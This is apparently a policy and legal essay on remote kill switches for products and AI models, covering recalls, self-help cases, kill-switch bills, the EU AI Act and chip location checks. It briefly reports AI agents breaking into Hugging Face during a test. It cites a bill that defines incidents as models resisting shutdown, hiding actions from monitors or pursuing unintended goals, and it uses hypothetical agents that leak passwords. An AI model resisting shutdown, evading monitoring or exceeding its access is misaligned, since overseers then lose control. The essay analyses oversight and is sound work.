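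Some customers want a kill switch in the systems they buy. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for the AI systems the state buys and to consider a "kill switch" for some of them, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A state agency that negotiates a kill-switch clause has agreed to it much more clearly than a consumer who clicks through long terms of service.

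### Apple's undisclosed slowdown

In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update, iOS 10.2.1, that slowed the processor in some phones with worn batteries. A worn battery can't always supply enough power for a sudden burst of work, and the phone may switch itself off. Slowing the processor prevented this, but Apple did not clearly tell owners that their phones might become slower. It confirmed the slowdown in December 2017, after a software developer published speed measurements that suggested it.

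Authorities and customers in several countries took action:

| Date | Who acted | Amount | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Italy's competition authority | €10 million fine | Apple pressed owners to install updates without explaining the effects, and gave them too little information about batteries |
| February 2020 | France's consumer-protection authority | €25 million fine | Apple did not tell owners that updates could slow their phones |
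| March 2020 | American customers, in a class action | $310 million to $500 million settlement | Apple degraded phones without the owners' knowledge |
| November 2020 | More than 30 American states | $113 million settlement | Apple misled customers about batteries and performance |

Apple denied wrongdoing in the American cases. It had a reasonable technical argument, because many people would prefer a slow phone to one that dies mid-call. If Apple had explained the change and offered a setting to turn it off, it would probably have avoided most of the trouble. It added such a setting in 2018.

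The secrecy also cost some owners money. A new battery, which Apple then sold for $79, would have restored the phone's speed. Owners who didn't know this might have spent several hundred dollars on a new phone instead. Under the FTC's unfairness test, this would probably count as harm that owners could not reasonably avoid, because they didn't know why their phones were slow.

### Revlon's warehouses

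Electronic self-help is when a seller or licensor disables a product to enforce its own claim without first going to court. In October 1990, the software company Logisticon used phone lines to get into the computers of the cosmetics company Revlon and disable programs that it said Revlon had not properly paid for. Revlon sued, claiming it had lost money because two warehouses couldn't ship products, according to a digest of a Wall Street Journal article in Exploit Database's archive. The companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

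In many such disputes, the customer refuses to pay because it thinks the software doesn't work properly. A court would have to decide who was right before awarding the seller any money. A seller that can switch off the software puts pressure on the customer before a court has ruled, and that pressure may be out of proportion to the debt. For example, a company that owes $200,000 and loses $500,000 for every day its warehouses are closed (invented figures) may pay the same day, even if it has a good case.

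Some courts have been unsympathetic to sellers that disable what they have sold. In Rubicon v United Paints, the supplier of a computer system had installed a time lock, which shut the customer out. In 2000 England's Court of Appeal found that the supplier had breached the law on the sale of goods. The customer's loss was the full price it had paid, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited*, which also notes that there are very few cases about time locks. *Lessons from some software / support related lawsuits* cites an American case, Clayton X-Ray v Professional Systems, in warning companies not to settle disputes by locking customers out of their own systems and data.

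Article 2B, a model American software law drafted in the 1990s, would have let sellers of digital works use electronic self-help after a breach of contract (Cohen 1998, *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help*). It would also have let them prevent unauthorised uses in advance through what it called electronic "regulation of performance".

Article 2B became the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) in 1999. An early version prohibited electronic self-help in mass-market transactions. In other transactions, the customer had to agree separately to the term allowing self-help, and the seller had to give at least 15 days' notice. The seller also couldn't use self-help if doing so would foreseeably cause substantial injury to public health or safety. In 2002 the drafters banned electronic self-help altogether. However, a model law has no force until a state enacts it, and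 only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA.

UCITA still allowed a program to stop working at the end of an agreed term. This is reasonable for a one-year licence, since the customer has had what she paid for. It is less clearly reasonable for a product that needs a new permission every few days, like the AI chips in the licensing proposals. A supplier in a dispute with a chip's owner could decline to send the next permission. The old permission would formally have expired, but the effect on the owner would be much the same as it was on Revlon when its supplier disabled its warehouse software.

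American law on physical goods is even less settled. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender can repossess a car without going to court after the borrower defaults, as long as it doesn't breach the peace. Article 9 doesn't mention remote disablement. According to The ALI Adviser, a few states have passed rules on this, but in most of the country the law doesn't specify whether remote disablement counts as repossession, and so doesn't limit it.

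The breach-of-the-peace rule works when a lender sends someone to tow the car, because the owner may come out and object, and the person towing it then usually has to leave. A lender that disables the ignition remotely doesn't meet the owner. This avoids fights, but it also removes the owner's chance to object and could leave her stranded far from home.

### What a safety regulator can order

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the CPSC can order a company that made, imported or sold a dangerous product to repair it, replace it or refund its price. The agency must first offer a hearing. The owner of a recalled toaster doesn't have to return it, but she can't lawfully sell it.

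The Act doesn't specifically mention remote disablement. The Note 7 recall didn't settle whether the CPSC could order a company to disable its products, because Samsung acted voluntarily, in cooperation with the agency. If Samsung had refused to write the final update, the CPSC could have argued that stopping the phones from charging was part of an adequate remedy. A company might reply that a law about repairs, replacements and refunds doesn't authorise the agency to make people's property useless.

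Governments can sometimes stop a product using other powers that weren't designed for that purpose. The order that led Anthropic to disable two hosted models in June 2026 was based on export controls, according to James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

### Court orders that reach people's homes

In TiVo v. EchoStar, an American court ordered EchoStar to disable video recorders in its customers' homes. EchoStar supplied satellite television receivers that could record programmes, and a jury had found that some of them infringed a patent owned by TiVo, a rival maker of recorders. The jury awarded TiVo about $74 million.

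The court's injunction required EchoStar to stop making and selling the infringing receivers and to disable recording in existing ones, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Tivo v Echostar*. Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit Alters Test for Contempt in Patent Cases* quotes an exception for 192,708 units already in subscribers' hands, apparently because TiVo's damages covered those. When an appeals court upheld the disablement order in 2011, "millions of DVRs" still faced a shutdown, according to Benton Institute's *Appeals Court Affirms That Dish Must Disable DVRs In TiVo Case*.

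EchoStar never disabled the recorders. Courthouse News reported that it sent the receivers new software that changed how they played recordings, hoping to avoid infringing the patent. The trial judge held EchoStar in contempt, and the appeals court agreed that it had violated the order to disable the recorders. WilmerHale's *Patent Contempt* explains that the order clearly told EchoStar to turn off all recording in those receivers. If EchoStar thought the order went too far, it should have objected in its first appeal.

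The new software may therefore have avoided infringing the patent without excusing EchoStar from the order, which applied to particular receivers whether or not they still infringed. According to Law360 (2011), EchoStar might well have designed around the patent and still faced a $90 million sanction.

Customers who had done nothing wrong and were not parties to the case stood to lose a feature they used every day. American judges must consider hardship and the public interest before granting a patent injunction, but this is weaker protection than a chance to argue one's own case. The customers kept their recorders because in May 2011 EchoStar and its sister company, Dish Network, agreed to pay TiVo $500 million. TiVo could use the threat of a shutdown to get a much larger payment than the jury had awarded. It might not have had the same leverage over a manufacturer that had no remote access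 to its products after selling them.

A court can also authorise the government to act directly on people's computers. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program used by hackers working for China, from about 4,258 American computers and networks. A federal court in Pennsylvania had issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024.

The PlugX malware included a command that made it delete itself. Infected computers regularly contacted a server that French police, working with the security company Sekoia, had gained control of. The FBI tested the command to check that it removed PlugX without affecting the computer's ordinary functions or collecting the owner's files. It sent the command to infected computers in the United States, then notified their owners through their internet providers.

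The owners hadn't consented to the deletion, but hardly anyone wants a foreign hacker's program on their computer. Someone who downloads an AI model usually wants it and may be doing nothing illegal with it, so a judge would have much less reason to let the FBI delete it without asking them.

The method wouldn't transfer easily either, because a file of weights doesn't contact a server as PlugX did. To delete the file, the FBI would have to find out which computers had a copy and then break into each one some other way.

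### Recall under the EU AI Act

The EU's general product safety rules define a recall as a measure aimed at getting a product back from the person who has it. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, extends the idea to software. Under Article 3, recalling an AI system means any measure aimed at returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it. Withdrawal means preventing a system from being supplied to new users.

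Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

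A provider could comply fairly easily for a hosted or vendor-managed model, but once people have downloaded the weights, it could only try to stop further downloads and warn users.

Whether this would be enough depends partly on the word "aimed". The definition covers measures that aim at disabling a system, so a provider could argue that it has carried out a recall once it has taken every reasonable step, even if many copies still work. This seems the better reading, since fining a provider for failing to do something impossible wouldn't disable any copies. The Commission could reply that the provider made the recall impossible by publishing the weights. That would be a reason to regulate publication, but by the time of a recall the weights would already have been published.

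The definition has two other gaps. It refers to AI systems that the provider has made available to "deployers", and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A hobbyist with a model on her laptop therefore doesn't seem to be covered. The definition also refers to AI systems rather than the models that Article 93 covers. A system usually includes a model and the software that makes it usable, and the Act doesn't separately define recall of a model.

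For the hypothetical agent that leaks passwords, a recall would mostly require the developer to do what it could already do voluntarily. But an official recall might get more attention than the developer's own warning. It would also give businesses a good reason to stop using the model, because they would find it harder to defend themselves after an accident if they had ignored a recall.

### The copies that SB 1047 left out

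SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers, before training a very large AI model, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This duty did not cover downloaded copies. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power, and to some models that other developers made by fine-tuning them.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and stopping all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. Some people who worked on open models had worried that an earlier version would make developers responsible for shutting down every copy, which would in effect have banned publishing weights. The limit to controlled copies let developers publish a model without promising to shut down copies they had no way to stop.

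To address the risks of published copies, the bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run a covered model. Operators could then have stopped a downloaded copy running on hardware rented from them, even though the developer couldn't.

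Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting.

### The American shutdown bill of July 2026

Congressman Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI model. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

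The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. SB 1047 uses the same dollar figure. Because the draft counts cloud prices, a developer can't avoid coverage by showing that it spent less using its own chips. But cloud prices can fall, and the draft doesn't specify which year's price to use. If a model took $120 million of computing power to train and prices then fell by a quarter, the same work would cost $90 million, and the model might no longer be covered.

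A company is covered only if it meets three further conditions:

1. It operates the AI system, or a product that includes it.
2. It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. The department would have to consider also requiring milder options, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

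After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself and the department would get no direct access to its servers. Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include cases in which a model interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitoring system or pursues a goal that nobody intended.

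The fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model could owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The draft gives users no similar right of appeal. The company only has to notify them as far as practicable, although a hospital or small business might lose more from the shutdown than the developer.

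### Does the bill reach released weights?

The draft has no clause about weights that a company has already released. It probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights, because such a developer doesn't provide a hosted service or programming interface. The developer could be covered if "similar mechanism" included a download page, but in the listed examples the company runs the model for the user, which it doesn't do when the user downloads the weights.

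The answer is less clear for a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. The draft requires it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" from running. The company can comply if that means only the copies on its servers, but not if it means every copy, in which case the bill would in effect prohibit large companies from publishing their biggest models. SB 1047 avoided this problem by referring to models the developer controlled, and a similar phrase would fix the draft.

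The Secretary could also later widen the draft's definitions to include published models, or exempt those models. The draft requires annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems, and one factor to consider is how a company makes its weights available. A business that wanted to publish a model would have to plan for either change.

The draft may apply to some copies of open models in another way, because it covers companies that operate an AI system even if they didn't develop it. A cloud company that hosted a large open-weight model and earned at least $500 million from it would have to be able to shut down its own copies. A user with the same model on her own hardware would not be affected, and the draft exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use.

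A company that receives an emergency order must stop the model but, unlike in a recall, must preserve its weights, presumably so that investigators can find out what went wrong.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and this one began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents got into another company's systems. Even then, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and an unreleased model might not qualify.

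In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also worries that companies would do only what the official standard requires, which resembles Newsom's point about false security. His doubt about speed seems reasonable, since the Secretary must establish that an incident has happened and consult two other officials before issuing an order. However, the duty to maintain a working switch could help a company that wanted to act sooner.

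Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who activates them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. Lieu's draft is fairly clear about who gives the order but vaguer about when, because a model that pursues an unintended goal could be anything from a dangerous agent to a program that misunderstood its instructions.

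### Where the bill stands

The bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. He may then have a better chance, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and elected him to their fourth-highest post in the House. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

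Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before an incident occurred, including on models that a company uses only internally. An order could therefore apply before a company published the weights, when there may still be only one set to control. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

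Senator John Kennedy tried on 16 September to speed up a bill that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy said his bill would apply to companies that sell AI models, so it is unclear what it would require of a company that gives one away.

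## Would a remote switch for locally run AI be legitimate?

A remote switch for a locally run AI model could be legitimate if it protected other people from serious harm and whoever controlled it could not freely use it for other purposes. A vendor-managed model could have such a switch with fairly little burden on its users. For open-weight models, a working switch would have to control people's hardware, which needs a much stronger justification.

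A remote switch is lawful if the law permits it, and legitimate if the people it affects, including those who lose something from its use, have good reason to accept it. A bookseller that clearly discloses that it may delete an e-book at any time may be acting lawfully in California, but a customer can still reasonably object if it deletes her book to save a little money. Conversely, if a private researcher had sent the self-delete command to computers infected with PlugX without the FBI's warrants, she might have committed a crime, yet most of the owners would probably have thanked her.

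A sensible first use is also not enough to justify building a switch, because the switch will still be there when somebody less careful takes over.

### The case for a switch

The main argument for a switch is that owners aren't entitled to endanger other people with their property. A Note 7 owner could accept the risk of burning her own hand, but not on behalf of the passenger in the next seat. An AI agent that breaks into strangers' computers raises the same problem. The best reply is that a model, unlike a battery, usually does harm only when somebody misuses it, so the law should punish that person and leave everyone else's copy alone. That reply works for fraud or harassment, but it is weak when the harm is irreversible or nobody can find the culprit, and it doesn't apply to an agent that misbehaves through no fault of its owner.

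All unaltered copies of a model also have the same weights and therefore the same defects. If a phrase makes one copy of an agent leak passwords, it will probably work on the others, and an attacker can send it to all of them in an afternoon. By contrast, only about one in 20,000 Note 7s had overheated in the two months after launch. However, one corrected version would also suit every copy, which favours quick updates over shutdowns. Every copy would also share the switch itself, which could be triggered falsely or captured. But retraining and testing a model can take weeks, and somebody has to decide whether the defective version keeps running in the meantime.

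Owners may also have little reason to switch off a risky agent themselves. Suppose an agent is worth $20 a month to its owner and has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of doing $50,000 of damage to somebody else. The expected damage is $50 a month, but the owner is $20 better off if she keeps it. An economist might suggest making her liable for the damage instead. She would then stop using the agent, but an owner who valued it at more than $50 a month would keep it. A remote switch would turn it off for both owners, regardless of what it was worth to them.

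Liability works only if the victim can trace the damage to the owner's copy of the agent and the owner can pay for it. An owner with $10,000 in savings can lose at most that much, so her expected cost is $10 a month and she still comes out ahead by keeping the agent. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would have to know who was running the agent.

### The case against a switch

*The End of Ownership* (2016), by the law professor Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz, argues that software licences are eroding people's freedom to use, lend, resell and repair things without the seller's permission. Someone who runs a model on her own computer still has much of this freedom. With a remote switch, she would keep it only as long as whoever controlled the switch allowed.

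Ownership has always had limits. A car owner may not drive on public roads without working brakes, and nobody may sell a recalled toaster. But these public rules apply to everyone and don't let the carmaker stop the car. The argument from ownership is therefore stronger against a switch that only the vendor controls than against a public safety rule.

Many people run models locally for privacy, for example because they don't want to send medical questions to a company. A remote switch doesn't have to read those questions, but whoever controls it needs to know which device a particular copy is on to stop that copy. A licence that needs renewing every few days can also reveal roughly when the device is in use. A vendor could reduce these problems by publishing a list of withdrawn models for every device to download and check privately, or by issuing licences a year in advance. Either method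 would give the vendor less control. For example, it could not tell who had ignored the list.

Buyers in other countries may also worry about losing their AI systems in a diplomatic dispute. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. Even if the accusation was baseless, a foreign hospital could not easily check, and it might lose its AI system over a dispute that had nothing to do with medicine. One solution is to require a signature from the buyer's own government before anyone can use the switch. This would protect the hospital, but it would make the switch useless if that government was the danger.

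Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, made the best-known argument about power in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He called devices that their makers can still change after the sale "tethered appliances". If a maker can change a device, a court or government can order the maker to do so, as in the TiVo case he discussed. A switch meant for dangerous models could later stop models that criticise a government or compete with the switch holder's own products.

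Zittrain also took the dangers of open systems seriously, fearing that malware would drive people from computers they could freely program to tethered appliances. Supporters of a switch can reply that, after a disaster caused by an open model, the public might likewise accept much harsher controls than a limited switch. This is speculative, but it gives people who value open models a reason to care how dangerous ones are handled.

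A switch could also hinder independent research, because researchers need the exact version of a model to repeat an experiment or study a defect. A vendor that could delete every copy could also delete the evidence of whether the deletion was justified. An exemption for isolated research machines would solve much of this problem, provided that somebody other than the vendor decided who qualified, since Newag, for example, would probably not have approved Dragon Sector's research.

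### Nvidia's promise and its location checks

The most active dispute about such a switch concerns AI chips. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that GPUs run inside CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

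In its post, Nvidia contrasted such a switch with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe. The distinction is sensible, but some of the post's objections apply only to secret backdoors, and a public scheme with several independent key holders would avoid them. The risk of a single point of failure would remain. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing a switch, because foreign customers may not want chips that another country can turn off.

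Nvidia has since accepted more monitoring. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform in different data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use the tool to verify which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

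This doesn't break the 2025 promise, because a location check doesn't stop a chip from working. But it moves away from the optional software that the post defended, because a customer must run this tool to satisfy its supplier.

### How a chip can show where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to catch smugglers who take American AI chips to places where export rules forbid them. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity cryptographically. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

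maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. If smugglers moved it from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, it would take at least about 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can make it seem closer only by extracting its secret key and having another machine respond.

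Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is cheap compared with the chips. A chip that failed the check would keep working.

### Does the Chip Security Act rule out a kill switch?

The clause that the bill's supporters cite as forbidding kill switches only says that the bill does not require them. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, writes that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says that nobody may construe the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

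The original bill had no such clause. The *Chip Security Act* that Huizenga (2025), a Republican congressman, introduced in the House would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce Department would also have had to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanisms it judged appropriate. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that this could mean slowing the chips or adding a kill switch, which was a fair reading of the 2025 text.

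The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That month FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged lawmakers to support the bill, partly because a clause in it kept the required mechanisms from affecting what a chip can do.

Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. The Secretary of Commerce therefore has no duty to require one, but the wording doesn't clearly prohibit it. The instruction to study ways of modifying chips is gone, but the Secretary must still assess "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use that seems appropriate, and may later require enhanced mechanisms. A Secretary who wanted a kill switch could argue that the clause allows one. A court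 might well disagree, since Congress would have had little reason to mention kill switches if it meant to allow them. Congress could settle the matter by writing that the Secretary "may not require" one.

The amendment is otherwise fairly narrow. It covers exported products for AI data centres and puts no requirements on chips in the United States. The Commerce Department could accept on-site audits or statements from a trusted American company instead of a timed signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for by moving evidence elsewhere.

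### The defence bill and Foster's operating licences

By 3 December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the text of its Armed Services Committee. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act. Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers then circulated revised wording, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

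The push had gained support from a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under investigation for smuggling. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, the head of an advocacy group said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was as much as a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

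Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, co-sponsors the Chip Security Act. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence, a measure the act left out (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). According to the news site Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review, he now plans to propose operating licences for advanced processors in 2027, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

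Foster also said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply with the location rules. Nvidia did not confirm this. An industry association it belongs to had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

The legitimacy of Foster's licence would depend largely on whether it expired. If a chip needed permission only once, the licence would block chips smuggled before activation but not those smuggled afterwards. If chips needed regular renewals, the issuer could shut down a working data centre by not renewing their licences. Every objection about foreign dependence would then apply, and the law would do more than check a chip's location, contrary to what was promised.

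### Conditions for a justified switch

The arguments on both sides suggest seven conditions for using a switch:

1. The product seriously endangers people other than its owner. If the owner alone is at risk, the vendor can warn her and let her decide.
2. Outsiders can review the evidence. Otherwise, a vendor could describe a commercial dispute as a safety problem.
3. The holder takes the least drastic step that would deal with the danger, such as blocking one function before stopping the whole product.
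4. Owners get notice and, where possible, time to find a replacement.
5. Owners get compensation, because they lose something for other people's safety. Having to pay also discourages careless use of the switch.
6. Somebody independent of the vendor makes or confirms the decision.
7. There is a way back if the decision turns out to be wrong.

The first condition is essential, because even good notice and generous refunds can't make up for a trivial reason. The others can be relaxed in an emergency. If an agent is attacking hospitals, its vendor should stop it at once and explain later. An independent body could then have three days to confirm the decision, and unless it did, the agent would start again by default. Outside reviewers could also see sensitive evidence, such as the phrase that triggers a defect, before the public does.

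The three older cases did rather differently on these conditions:

| Condition | Note 7 | Kindle | Revolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk to others | Yes, from fires | No, only lost sales | No |
| Reviewable evidence | Mostly: the CPSC published incident counts, but they were inconsistent | No: Amazon first gave customers the wrong reason | No hazard to review |
| Least drastic step | Mostly: charge limits came first | No: Amazon could have paid for lawful copies | No: Nest could have let owners use another server |
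| Notice | Yes, several weeks | Little or none | 75 days, but some owners may have missed it |
| Compensation | Refund or exchange | Price refunded at once, notes restored or $30 offered later | Full refunds, after complaints |
| Independent decision | Partly: the CPSC oversaw the recall and carriers could delay the update | No | No, though FTC staff investigated |
| Way back | None, but owners could get another phone | Yes, after at least six weeks | None |

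Samsung's shutdown was justified on the whole. Its main weakness was that it could not be reversed, but reactivating the phones would have brought back the fire hazard. Amazon's deletion fails the first condition, and its later offer to restore the books could not justify the decision, although it could repair the damage.

Revolv fits the conditions less well because Nest was ending a service, not containing a hazard. Requiring every company to run its servers until an independent body found a danger to the public would be unreasonable. A fairer test is whether Nest gave proper notice, compensated owners and let them keep the hubs working without Nest. It eventually handled notice and compensation reasonably well, but it didn't let owners keep the hubs working.

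### Three kinds of local model

A vendor-managed model could meet most of the conditions. If Google found that Gemini Nano was helping attackers break into other people's computers, it could replace the model in Chrome with an earlier or corrected version, which would be less drastic than removing it. Google could tell users through the browser and reverse the change with another update. Compensation would matter little to someone who got the model free with Chrome, but more to a business that had built a product on it.

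Google can currently act alone, so the missing condition is an independent decision. This seems acceptable for routine corrections, because outside review of every update would delay security fixes. Review would be worth the delay when a vendor removed a model or a major function against users' wishes. Users should also be able to save the old version for research on an isolated machine. If the defect endangered only the owner's files, Google could switch the model off by default but let the owner turn it back on after a clear warning.

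The case is less clear for a licensed model with locked weights. Suppose a hospital runs one on its own computers under a licence that the developer renews every 30 days. The hospital knew about the licence when it signed the contract, which partly answers the objection from ownership. But the developer could refuse to renew in order to put pressure on the hospital in a dispute over fees, much as Logisticon did to Revlon. The contract should therefore make renewal automatic unless an independent body agrees that the model endangers others, and leave disputes about money to the courts. A third party could hold spare keys in case the developer goes bankrupt.

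A shorter licence stops a dangerous copy sooner but leaves less time to fix a fault at the developer. If a danger appears at a random moment and the developer then refuses to renew, a copy keeps running for half the licence period on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day licence and half a day for a one-day licence. But with one-day licences, a fault at the developer could leave a hospital without its model by the next morning. A hospital should probably prefer the longer licence for a system that helps treat patients, and accept a shorter one for an agent that can act on other people's computers.

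An open-weight model has no remote switch, but the conditions can still guide milder steps. For example, a hosting company can stop running a dangerous model on its own servers while saving a copy for researchers and giving customers time to move their data. That is much easier to justify than disabling a model on someone's home computer, because the company is deciding what its own machines do.

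Hardware licences would have trouble meeting the third condition, because they would also burden people who had never downloaded the model. Foster's plan would be easier to defend if it covered only large data centres, which have few owners and can do the most damage. Even then, foreign owners would need a real right of appeal, preferably to a body outside the American government.

### How grave and how likely?

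People who agree on all seven conditions can still disagree about a particular switch because they disagree about the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing a vendor-managed agent for a week would cost a million users $30 each, or $30 million, and would prevent nearly all the harm from a suspected defect. If the defect would do $100 million of damage, the pause is worthwhile only if the defect is at least 30 per cent likely to be real, whereas a 0.3 per cent chance is enough if the damage would be $10 billion.

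No one can estimate a 0.3 per cent chance very accurately within a few hours. A shorter pause helps, because a one-day pause costs about $4.3 million and gives investigators time to test the agent. But a vendor could renew a one-day pause every morning, so the total length needs a limit. The holder of the switch should also need evidence about this particular agent, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, and if that were enough, the holder could stop all of them.

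The benefit of hardware licences also depends on how many dangerous users they would reach. Suppose the licences cost $500 million a year and prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, because the people most likely to misuse a model keep their old chips. They would then be worthwhile against a $10 billion disaster only if the annual chance of that disaster exceeded 25 per cent. For a $1 trillion disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, the threshold would be 0.25 per cent.

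A disaster with a 0.25 per cent annual chance would happen about once in 400 years, so no one can check the estimate against experience. Researchers can test whether existing models give real help to someone trying to cause such a disaster. But because chips take years to design and replace, a government would have to decide on licences before it could test the models that the licences were meant to stop.
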